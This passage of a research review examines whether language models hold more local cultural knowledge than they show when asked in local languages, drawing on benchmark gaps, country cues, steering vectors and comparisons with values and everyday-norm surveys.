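Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. The difference θ − b is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A model has a separate ability for each of its four scores, but a question has the same difficulty in both languages, so the difficulty cancels out when we compare a model's abilities in the two languages on the same questions.

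That gives three gaps:

- The global gap is a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English on culture-agnostic questions. It measures proficiency.
- The local gap is the same subtraction on culture-specific questions. It reflects proficiency and access to local knowledge together.
- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap. If it is positive, the local language helps with local questions more than proficiency alone would predict.

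The table gives the average gaps for four groups of languages, from the least resourced to the best resourced.

| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

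For Telugu and Nepali, the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. If a model answers a culture-agnostic question correctly half the time in English (odds of 1 to 1), switching to Telugu or Nepali multiplies the odds by e^(−1.22), or about 0.30, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 23 per cent. For a culture-specific question with the same starting odds, the switch multiplies the odds by e^(−0.27), or about 0.76, and the chance falls only to 43 per cent. The "masked advantage" of the title is that the models, though still worse in Telugu and Nepali, lose much less on local questions than their weak command of the languages would suggest.

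No model did better in the local language on the culture-agnostic questions, yet the knowledge gap was positive for 98 per cent of model-language combinations. The local gap, which is the one a user would notice, averaged 0.48 in favour of Chinese and 0.42 in favour of French, but it was negative or close to zero for most other languages.

### Which models do better in the local language

Zhang and colleagues tested four commercial models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most languages, all four did better on culture-specific questions in the local language than in English. Their proficiency penalties were among the smallest in the study, so the penalty hid little of this advantage. The local gap also grew with model size within most open-weight model families. Most of the studies whose results favoured English used models from 2023 and 2024, which probably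 explains much of their result.

A model's country of origin also matters. On Chinese culture-specific questions, the local gap averaged +1.07 for Chinese models and +0.28 for the others. For Arabic, it was +0.82 for models from the United Arab Emirates and −0.12 for the others, and for French, +0.70 for French models and +0.38 for the others. The knowledge gap was larger for the home models in all three cases. The groups are small, with six Chinese models, three French and two Emirati. The obvious explanation is that developers include more text from their own country, but Chinese developers may also be more likely to have trained on the published Chinese exam that supplied the questions.

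Regional adaptation seems to improve a model's language proficiency more easily than its local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested five adapted models, two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five answered local questions better in their own language than in English, while general models on average did about equally well in both or worse in the local language. The adapted models' global gap also shrank, to an average of −0.42. But the knowledge gap rose only for the Greek and Polish models. For the Persian and Arabic models it was slightly lower than for general models, which suggests that adaptation mainly improved their proficiency in those languages. Five models with different training histories aren't enough to settle this, and a later section covers experiments that control the training.

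### Translation, memorised exams and guessing

The weakest point in the design is the direction of translation. The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into Telugu, and the culture-specific questions from Telugu into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the Telugu score on the first set and the English score on the second. Both errors make the knowledge gap larger. The experiment by Ying and colleagues has the same problem.

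To produce the whole gap for Telugu and Nepali, translation in each direction would have to lower the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.48, enough to reduce the chance of answering correctly from 50 to 38 per cent. That seems too large an effect for ordinary mistakes. When Etori and colleagues had people correct a machine translation into Latvian, scores rose by only three points. Zhang and colleagues also removed the worst English translations, which made up 7 per cent of the Nepali questions and none of the Telugu ones. But an accurate translation can still lose the local word that would have led the model to the answer.

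Memorised exams would bias the results in the same way. MMLU has been online in English since 2020, and models may remember some of its answers. They may also have seen the original Chinese or Korean exams, but not the researchers' new English translations. A model that only recognised old exam papers would then appear to have local knowledge that it recalls best in the local language.

INCLUDE-2.0, published by Romanou and colleagues in November, is a better check. All its questions, including those in mathematics and science, come from local sources and were translated into English by GPT-5.5, so translation affects both kinds of question in the same direction. About 78 per cent of the questions had not appeared in earlier public benchmarks, although some of the exams may have been online. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model scored in the original language than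 in English.

| Model | Culture-agnostic questions | Well-documented facts about a place | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language even on culture-agnostic questions. It is unlikely to be better at science in 90 other languages than in English, so translation loss or memorised exams probably explain much of that difference. Subtracting the difference leaves an advantage of 6.3 points on facts from local sources. For the other three commercial models, the same subtraction leaves 5 to 8 points. For well-documented facts, it leaves almost nothing. One would expect this pattern if models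 learned widely known facts in many languages and folk practices mainly in one.

The commercial models' extra advantage is roughly 0.2 to 0.35 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, less than half of the gaps in their table. This is a loose comparison because the models and languages differ, but it suggests that the masked advantage is real and smaller than the first estimate. Some of the remaining advantage could still be translation loss, because the names of local dishes and instruments are harder to translate than algebra, and nobody checked all of GPT-5.5's translations.

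One result in the same study suggests the opposite. Romanou and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right in English but wrong in the original language. For 16 of the 20 open-weight models, this happened slightly more often on regional questions than on culture-agnostic ones, by at most 5.8 points. But the count leaves out questions that a model got wrong in English and right in the original language. Models also guess more on hard regional questions, and guessing makes them switch between right and wrong answers more often.

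Guessing causes another problem for the Rasch model, which has no minimum score. On questions with four options, an AI model that knows nothing will still be right about 25 per cent of the time, so a fall to 23 per cent, as in the worked example, shouldn't normally happen. This matters if the culture-specific questions are harder. Suppose that switching to Telugu makes a model lose a third of the answers it knows on both sets, taking it from 60 to 40 per cent on the easier set and from 30 to 20 per cent on the culture-specific one. With lucky guesses included, its scores would fall from 70 to 55 and from 47.5 to 40. In log-odds, the first fall is 0.65 and the second only 0.31. The formula would therefore give a knowledge gap of +0.34, even though the language had the same effect on both sets.

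Guessing can't explain the commercial models' results. It shrinks differences between scores, but it can't make a model do better in the local language on culture-specific questions but worse on culture-agnostic ones. In INCLUDE-2.0, guessing would make the advantage on the hard local questions look smaller than it is. The evidence is weaker for small models in low-resource languages because their scores are closest to chance.

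Zhang and colleagues dropped any model that scored 35 per cent or less on any set of questions, so their results are of little use for judging models that can barely read a language. All the questions were multiple choice, and the models answered without reasoning first. Some languages also had few culture-specific questions: 73 for Japanese, 75 for Polish and 129 for Telugu.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker results in a local language often come from limited proficiency, not from missing cultural knowledge. The role of proficiency is well supported, but the design cannot rule out missing knowledge, because the knowledge gap measures the difference between two languages and so leaves out facts that the model lacks in both. Romanou and colleagues classed 13.6 per cent of their regional questions as knowledge-dark, meaning that the models could not answer them in either language,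 so better proficiency in a language such as Hausa would not help. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these.

### Adding the user's country

The questions in these experiments made clear which country they were about. But a user in Istanbul who wants to know the legal drinking age will usually ask in Turkish without naming the country. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this situation with seven models, mostly from 2024. The models chose between an American answer and a local one to questions such as which name the user most likely has (Sergey or Bill) or which city the user most likely lives in (Chicago or Istanbul). The local answer counted as correct.

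The study compared English questions that began with a country cue, such as "I live in Turkey", with local-language questions that had no cue. The English questions with the cue nearly always scored higher. The average difference was 35 percentage points for the smaller version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for the larger one. For two sizes of Llama 3.1, it was 37 and 20 points. GPT-4o had the smallest differences on average: 7 points for Turkish, 10 for Russian, 12 for French and 15 for Bengali. The largest difference for any model was 68 points, for the small multilingual model Aya Expanse in Bengali.

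This comparison changes the language and the cue at the same time. A model with poor Bengali would do badly in Bengali even if it knew where the user lived, and that may account for much of Aya's 68 points. Veselovsky and colleagues also tested the cue alone by keeping the question in the local language and putting a single local word in front of it, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul". The difference for the smaller Gemma fell from 38 to 21 points in Turkish and from 39 to 10 in Russian. For GPT-4o in Bengali, it fell from 15 to 6. Since the language stayed the same, much of the original difference must come from the missing cue.

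Naming the user's language in the prompt, without naming a country, raised GPT-4o's share of local answers from 78 per cent with no cue to 89 per cent, the same as with a country cue. The language of a Turkish question is already obvious, but it influenced GPT-4o's answers more when a sentence stated it. The smaller Llama improved only from 56 to 65 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the country cue.

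The evidence that models have local knowledge they don't use is therefore good, but the test is easy. Matching Istanbul to Turkey requires very little local knowledge. The scoring also gave no credit for refusing to answer, though it is reasonable not to guess where a stranger lives. Without a cue, GPT-4o refused to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names.

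The results also fit the English default less well than they first seem to. Adding "I live in the United States" to an English question raised the share of American answers by 16 to 43 percentage points, but it should have changed very little if the models already treated users as American. On a harder version with five options, each from a different country, the smaller Gemma chose the American option 22 per cent of the time in English without a cue, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers asked it in English for a recipe for "a local dish", it gave one for a Tuscan bread soup. These answers look more like those of a model with no default country than one with an American default.

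Naming the country also has drawbacks. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five of the models 24 open-ended writing prompts, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. With a country cue, the answers to a prompt resembled one another more, although the change was very small for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, also rated the answers as more stereotyped. The researchers did not ask people from the countries concerned. A user who adds "I live in Turkey" to get the right drinking age may also get stereotyped details, such as a bazaar in a child's bedtime story that doesn't need one.

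### Steering without a cue

Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to get the benefit of the cue without putting it in the prompt. They recorded the hidden states of the smaller Gemma for questions with a country cue and for the same questions without one. The average difference between the two is a steering vector, a direction in the model's hidden states that stands for "answer for this country". They added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model wrote its answer:

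new hidden state = old hidden state + α × steering vector

The number α sets the strength. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer from two options. The vector in the third column is an average over the other countries in the study, so it contains nothing taken from the country in the row.

| Country | No cue (%) | Steered (%) | Steered with other countries' vectors (%) | Country named (%) |
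|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 63 | 79 | 69 | 89 |
| France | 55 | 65 | 59 | 88 |
| Russia | 53 | 76 | 69 | 88 |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 68 | 92 |

Steering recovered between about 30 per cent (France) and 65 per cent (Russia) of the improvement that the cue produced. Steering added no facts to the model, so the additional correct answers must come from what the model had already learned. A vector made only from questions about names also worked on questions about food and customs. The researchers picked the layer and steering strength that worked best for each country, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

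The most surprising result is in the third column, where a vector built without Turkish examples made the model answer more like a Turkish person when the question was in Turkish. The vector may carry a general signal to answer for the place where the language is spoken, or it may just push the model away from the American option. With five options, avoiding the American one isn't enough to find the local answer, yet the general vector still raised the share of Turkish answers from 29 to 44 per cent and of Russian answers from 29 to 57 per cent. The share of French answers rose only from 23 to 29 per cent. Naming the country produced local answers 84 to 91 per cent of the time in the same test.

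Steering is also imprecise. When the model was steered with the Turkish vector and asked in English for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which it correctly placed in the Levant. Asked for a local dish, it gave a Syrian dip. The Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu, and the Russian vector produced a borscht that the model labelled Ukrainian. These are single examples, but they resemble the mistakes on knowledge tests, where models that lacked facts about one place gave facts about a neighbouring place instead.

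In open-ended writing, GPT-4o rated the steered answers less stereotyped than the cued ones in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. However, steering lowered the model's score on MMLU by 2 to 4 points and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 8 to 11. Those losses are a serious drawback for a developer when adding a sentence to the prompt works better, though that sentence makes the answers more clichéd.

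### Asking a model to write down what it knows

Producing an answer is harder than choosing between options, and on this harder task the evidence again favours English. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, asked GPT-4o to write out what people do in everyday situations in China, Indonesia, Japan, Egypt and England. The model produced chains of actions, such as the steps from a marriage proposal to a wedding, in English and in the local language, with the country named in the prompt both times. Two native speakers per country then judged whether each link was correct and specific to the culture, and whether the chain made sense.

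Raters judged more of the English links correct than the local-language links for all four non-English-speaking countries. The difference was largest for Indonesia (81 against 71 per cent) and under two points for China. They also judged more of the English links culturally specific for China (81 against 59 per cent), Japan (73 against 56) and Egypt (57 against 13), while the two languages were about equal for Indonesia. However, chains in Japanese made sense to the raters more often than English chains about Japan (64 against 43 per cent).

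Tonga and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the masked advantage. They had no culture-agnostic comparison, so the result reflects both GPT-4o's knowledge of Egypt and its ability to write Arabic, and writing a coherent chain of events takes more proficiency than picking an option. They also tested only one model, from 2024.

The Egyptian figure may partly reflect how people write for different readers. People writing about Egypt in English usually explain what is Egyptian about a custom, while people writing in Arabic for Egyptians do not need to. A model that learned from both would produce more recognisably Egyptian statements in English, and an Egyptian rater asked to identify what is specific to Egypt would prefer them. The study also used Modern Standard Arabic, which people read and write across the Arab world but Egyptians do not speak at home. A model writing in it may be less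 likely to mention things that are true only of Egypt.

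## Comparisons with surveys of values and everyday norms

Egyptians can say whether a model is right about what they eat for breakfast, but questions such as whether divorce is acceptable or whether one may sing on a bus have no correct answer. Surveys record how answers to such questions differ between countries, so researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of a country's population. The most common source of human answers is the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples of adults about religion, family, work and politics since 1981.

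Some researchers ask a model for its own answers, to see whose values they resemble by default. Others ask it to predict what people in a named country would say, which tests its knowledge of them. A model could predict Jordanians' answers accurately and still give answers typical of Danes when asked for its own.

### Early results with GPT models

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's models ten of the survey's questions in English. The latest version of the paper covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the same ten questions to place countries on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and gender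 equality.

When the prompt described the model only as an average human being, the countries closest to GPT-4o's answers were Finland, at a distance of 0.20, Andorra and the Netherlands. Jordan was the farthest, at 4.10. None of the three closest countries is English-speaking, so "American" is too narrow a description of the values GPT-4o expressed by default.

Telling GPT-4o that it was born and living in a particular country reduced the average distance between its answers and local ones from 2.42 to 1.57 across the 107 countries and territories. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the instruction didn't help for 29 per cent of the places, and for Finland the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

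In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether the amount of online text in a language could explain a model's errors on survey questions. They asked GPT-4o to answer 94 questions as a citizen of a named country, in a language spoken there, for 21 country-language pairs. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the surveyed average by at least half of that average. The number of websites in the language (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72 per cent for the older GPT-4-turbo.

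This fits the idea that models lack knowledge about societies that write little online, but the measure is crude. On a ten-point scale, it counts an answer of 3 as an error when the average is 2, but not an answer of 5 when the average is 8. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which has many websites but an unusually high error rate. Including it would probably have weakened the relationship. Hindi and Swahili had fewer errors than expected from their number of websites. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because many people in India and Kenya use English. If so, a model can learn about a society from text in a language other than the one it is answering in.

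The native speakers who checked the questionnaires also found that the English survey asks whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, while the Vietnamese version asks whether they suffer when she spends too much time working. The Vietnamese wording is easier to agree with, so some of the differences between countries in the survey may be differences in translation.

### Multilingual skill and cultural fit

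If models learn a society's values along with its language, those that are better at Danish should give answers closer to those of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English with Google's Gemma models, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and a series of OpenAI models. Without naming a country, they asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and counted how many of the ten were in favour. They compared these shares with the real ones across many topics. Unlike a single answer, a share can capture disagreement within a country. For example, about 8 per cent of Danes oppose abortion, compared with nearly 40 per cent of Americans.

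Among the Gemma models, those with better multilingual skills matched the local population better in all four languages. For OLMo, this was true only in Danish and Dutch. For the OpenAI models, there was no clear relationship in Danish or Dutch, and in English and Portuguese the more skilled models matched the local population less well. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skills may help a weak model follow the instructions at all and then stop helping, but they didn't test this.

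Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the answers were closer to American values than to local ones. They were for all nine models in Portuguese, one in Danish and none in Dutch. In English, all nine models gave answers closer to American values than to those of other English-speaking countries. The researchers think the number of countries that share a language matters, because nearly all Danish text comes from Denmark, while Portuguese text comes from a mix of Brazil, Portugal and other countries. That would also explain why models distinguish so poorly between Arabic-speaking countries. But Danish and Dutch are languages of rich northern European countries, whose values were close to those of GPT models even in English, so results from these four languages can't show whether the explanation is right.

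None of the models matched any population very closely. The best correlations were about 0.7, whereas most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, although the formulas for the two sets of correlations differ slightly. The models were also less consistent than people when asked about the same topic again, so some of the differences between the models are probably noise.

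### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The World Values Survey covers big issues such as God and democracy, but a user is more likely to need to know whether they can take a phone call in a restaurant. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing or flirting, with one of ten situations. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

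The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. The main prompts were in English and always named the society.

The researchers measured two things separately. The first was compression, a model's underestimation of the differences between societies. They divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages, so a ratio below 1 indicates compression. The second was how well the model's estimates matched the survey on which societies are more accepting, measured by the correlation between the two.

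An example with invented numbers shows why both are needed. Suppose four societies rate singing on a bus, and two models estimate the ratings.

| Society | Survey average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The standard deviation is 1.12 for the survey and 0.45 for each model, so both models have a ratio of 0.45 / 1.12 = 0.40. But Model A ranks the societies correctly and has a correlation of 1 with the survey, while Model B has a correlation of 0. Multiplying the estimates by 2.5 would make Model A's match the survey but would increase Model B's errors.

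The real models were much closer to Model B. The first two columns of figures below cover all 90 societies, with questions asked in English. The last two cover 16 societies and 30 scenarios for which the researchers also questioned the models in the language of the survey.

| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation | Ratio, English → local language | Correlation, English → local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
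| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.235 → 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 0.145 → 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.82 | 0.242 → 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.304 → 0.427 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and they were poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. Random error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the ratios of estimated to measured differences only to 0.47–0.54. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations between them to 0.26–0.40.

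Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so they were not just avoiding extreme numbers. They also ranked the scenarios much as people did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The models seem to predict accurately which behaviour people generally object to, but not which societies object to it more.

The English default can't be the main reason, because every prompt named the society. Eriksson and colleagues say their results don't show whether the models lack the knowledge, fail to retrieve it or have trouble turning it into a number. The differences between behaviours give some support to the idea that they lack the knowledge. GPT-5's correlations averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The researchers found that models did better on behaviour that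 people consider vulgar. They preregistered this prediction for the three later models and confirmed it. A likely reason is that travel guides and newspapers discuss where couples may kiss in public, while few people write down where it is odd to read a newspaper. This explanation is provisional, because the survey has only 15 behaviours.

Errors were also smaller for more developed societies, but most of this relationship disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how strongly its ratings varied between scenarios. Models may do better on Sweden partly because Swedish ratings are easier to predict, so the pattern may not simply reflect the familiar bias toward rich countries.

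#### Prompts in the local language

Asking in the local language improved every figure in the table, but the new ratios overstate the improvement. A prompt in Turkish might raise or lower all of a model's ratings for reasons unrelated to Turkey, and that would also widen the differences between societies. To check, Eriksson and colleagues asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When they switched from English to each society's own language, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but the share of the surveyed differences that the model recovered barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. The extra spread made Claude look more sensitive to culture without making it more accurate. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the recovered share rose, but by no more than the margin of error, and for GPT-5 it fell.

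Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A model that fully recovered the differences between them would score 1. The four models recovered essentially none of the differences, scoring between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The Saudi survey did not include the kissing scenarios, where models do best, but distinguishing the two countries on kissing alone would be of little use to people in either.

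#### When no society is named

The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The models' estimates for the United States were further from the average than those for at least 39 other societies, so this was not because they treat it as a typical country.

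But the ratings were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their real norms matched each model's answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models' default answers therefore resemble their own estimates for the United States more than they resemble Americans' survey answers. This is good evidence for a modest English default, since the models' estimates for all societies were so similar that the distances between them are small. An English prompt alone may also suggest an American setting, and this test doesn't show what happens when a user asks in Turkish without naming Turkey.

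The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70 per cent of respondents were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, the correlation with students' answers was 0.30, barely above the 0.28 for the general prompt. The survey also shared three questions with representative surveys, including one on belief in God, and the differences between societies were similar (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). The unrepresentative samples might explain some of the mismatch, but probably not most of it.

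### Whether Chinese prompts bring out Chinese values

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) makes the strongest claim that the language of a prompt affects the cultural tendencies in a model's answers. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT standard tests from cultural psychology in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent (putting the group ahead of a person's own goals) and more holistic (focusing on context rather than on objects and logic). ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern.

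The tests included rating statements about loyalty to a group and choosing between pairs of circles whose overlap represented closeness to family or colleagues. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, a summary from the lead researcher's business school, also describes a more practical test in which the researchers asked GPT to choose an advertising slogan for an insurance company. GPT preferred the slogan about "your future" in English and the one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

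Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the original tests had only 4 to 12 items per task and two models. They ran four similar experiments with 30 to 60 items each on eight models and found no overall effect of language. Language affected GPT-4.1's results in two of the experiments and ERNIE's in one, but did not affect those of Claude, Gemini or Grok in any. The journal that published the original study declined to publish the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

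The critique is less decisive than the number of models it tested would suggest. Sun and Wang had to write their own questions because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. They also made the models justify each answer, which could have changed the answers. In the experiment on how people explain behaviour, they told the model in both languages to respond as an average Chinese person. If this country cue works, the language of the prompt should make little further difference.

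Hu, Peng and colleagues published a larger experiment, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, in January 2026. They gave eight tasks to an American and a Chinese system in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 did the text and image-reading tasks, and two image generators did the drawing. They found no stable switch between an American and a Chinese way of answering.

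Some results went the expected way. Chinese prompts had real but tiny effects on how the models explained why an employee kept arriving late, raising the ratings for collective causes from 2.93 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale and lowering those for individual causes from 4.74 to 4.68. Other results went the opposite way. In experiments with people, East Asians tend to mention more background objects when they describe a scene, but the models mentioned more in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1).

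In another task, the models had to pick the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans with the dog. Hu and colleagues report no overall effect of language, with average scores of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, but only because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. As Lu and colleagues would predict, GPT-4o chose more East Asian-style pairs in Chinese than in English (8.90 against 7.30), while ERNIE chose fewer (5.30 against 6.78).

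The questions about feelings show a different influence. Americans generally say they would like to feel excited more often, and calm less often, than Chinese people do. In English, the models gave higher ratings to both feelings. When asked in English how often it would ideally like to feel calm, ERNIE gave the top rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner. That is plausible, since no human population answers so uniformly, but they did not compare the models with versions from before that training.

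Together, the three studies support a narrower claim than the first one made. The language of a prompt can shift some models' answers on some tasks, and GPT models seem more sensitive to Chinese than most, but prompting in Chinese does not reliably bring out a Chinese outlook. Even when answers shift in the right direction, showing that they are close to those of people in China would require comparing them with Chinese survey results.

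### Language compared with a country cue

In *LLMs and cultural values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026) studied the effects of the prompt's language and of explicitly naming a culture. Eriksson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that prompting in a local language can change the values a model expresses but does not necessarily overcome its default values.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared language cues with country cues. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. One prompt contained only the question in the local language. The others added a sentence in the same language that named the country in one of three ways. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the survey answers, compared with asking in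 English without naming a country. The distances for that English prompt were between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number in the table means that the models' answers moved further from the survey answers.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
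| Answer as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak it. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country cues worked about equally well. GPT-5.4 evidently contains more information about Jordanian opinion than it uses when a user just writes in Arabic or mentions being from Jordan.

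It is unclear, though, whether a model should use it. If a woman says she lives in Amman and asks whether divorce is acceptable, she has not asked for the average Jordanian opinion and may disagree with it. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this and say their scores measure closeness, not quality.

Even the best prompt closed only about a fifth of the distance. Some of the rest is unavoidable, because the study compares a single answer with a whole population, and no single answer can match a country that is evenly split. But the results by topic suggest that the models also lack knowledge. They improved most on religion and did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy. When asked to predict answers for China, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust in institutions that people there report. As with kissing and newspapers, the models did best on differences that outsiders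 often write about.

The models also improved most for countries whose values are far from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its default answers. GPT-4o had similar trouble with Finland. A country cue seems to produce a rough picture of that country's values, which helps if the model's default answers were far off and hurts if they were already close.

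Predictions by Jais, a smaller Arabic-focused model, moved away from the survey by 0.022 on average for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while those of the four general models moved closer. Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence of what a larger Arabic model could do.

### Variation within a country

Most of these comparisons use national averages. If half of a population chooses 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half chooses 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that always answers 5 or 6 will closely match it even though nobody in the population chose either number.

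In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as the average person from various countries. They placed 2,000 sampled answers per prompt on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The model's answers clustered tightly, with many on exactly the same spot, while real respondents spread across large parts of the map. The country prompts also moved the model's averages only part of the way toward each country's actual position.

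To get more variety, the researchers took real respondents' answers to the questions behind the map, turned them into short descriptions of each person's values, and asked models to answer other questions as that person. Averaged over many such people, the predictions came closer to the survey results, with the largest improvements for countries such as Ghana. This helps pollsters fill in missing answers, but the knowledge of Ghanaian values came from the survey, so the method can't be used for a community nobody has surveyed. The models' answers also remained much less varied than people's until the researchers adjusted the spread mathematically. Training on survey data is not an easy solution either, because it can make answers for different cultures more alike.

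People's opinions on different issues are also linked. For instance, those who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether models reproduce such links. He asked four small open models the same 143 survey questions many times, treated each run as one respondent, and calculated how the answers to every pair of questions were related.

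By this measure, the distance between two countries' populations ranges from 0.64 to 0.95. Of the models, a version of Mistral had average answers closest to Americans', but its distance from them was 1.62. Its simulated Americans gave the right answers on average, but their opinions were correlated in ways that real Americans' opinions aren't. A company that used them to predict which customers would object to an advertisement could easily be misled.

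### How much a survey answer says about a model

Libovický also found that technical choices can change the result completely. He had the model give a number either straight away or after its reasons, and chose each token either by always taking the most probable one or by picking at random according to the model's probabilities. He measured the average squared difference between the model's answers and survey answers. On this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

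When Mistral gave its reasons before answering, its difference from Americans depended on how the tokens were chosen. Picking them at random gave a difference of 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. Picking the most probable tokens gave 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran. These models are small and several years behind the best ones, which may give more consistent results. Eriksson and colleagues' main results held up when they changed the question's wording and the rating scale. Still, a claim that a model "has" Finnish or American values means little without the exact procedure used to measure them.

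A bigger doubt is whether survey answers predict what a model does in ordinary use. People's answers to the World Values Survey are related to their real behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn that one can't assume the same of models, which may arrive at their answers very differently. Choosing a number from 1 to 10 is also unlike writing a letter to a landlord or advising someone on a marriage. None of the studies described here tested whether a model's survey answers predict its replies to such requests, although some audits of advice compare replies with survey data.

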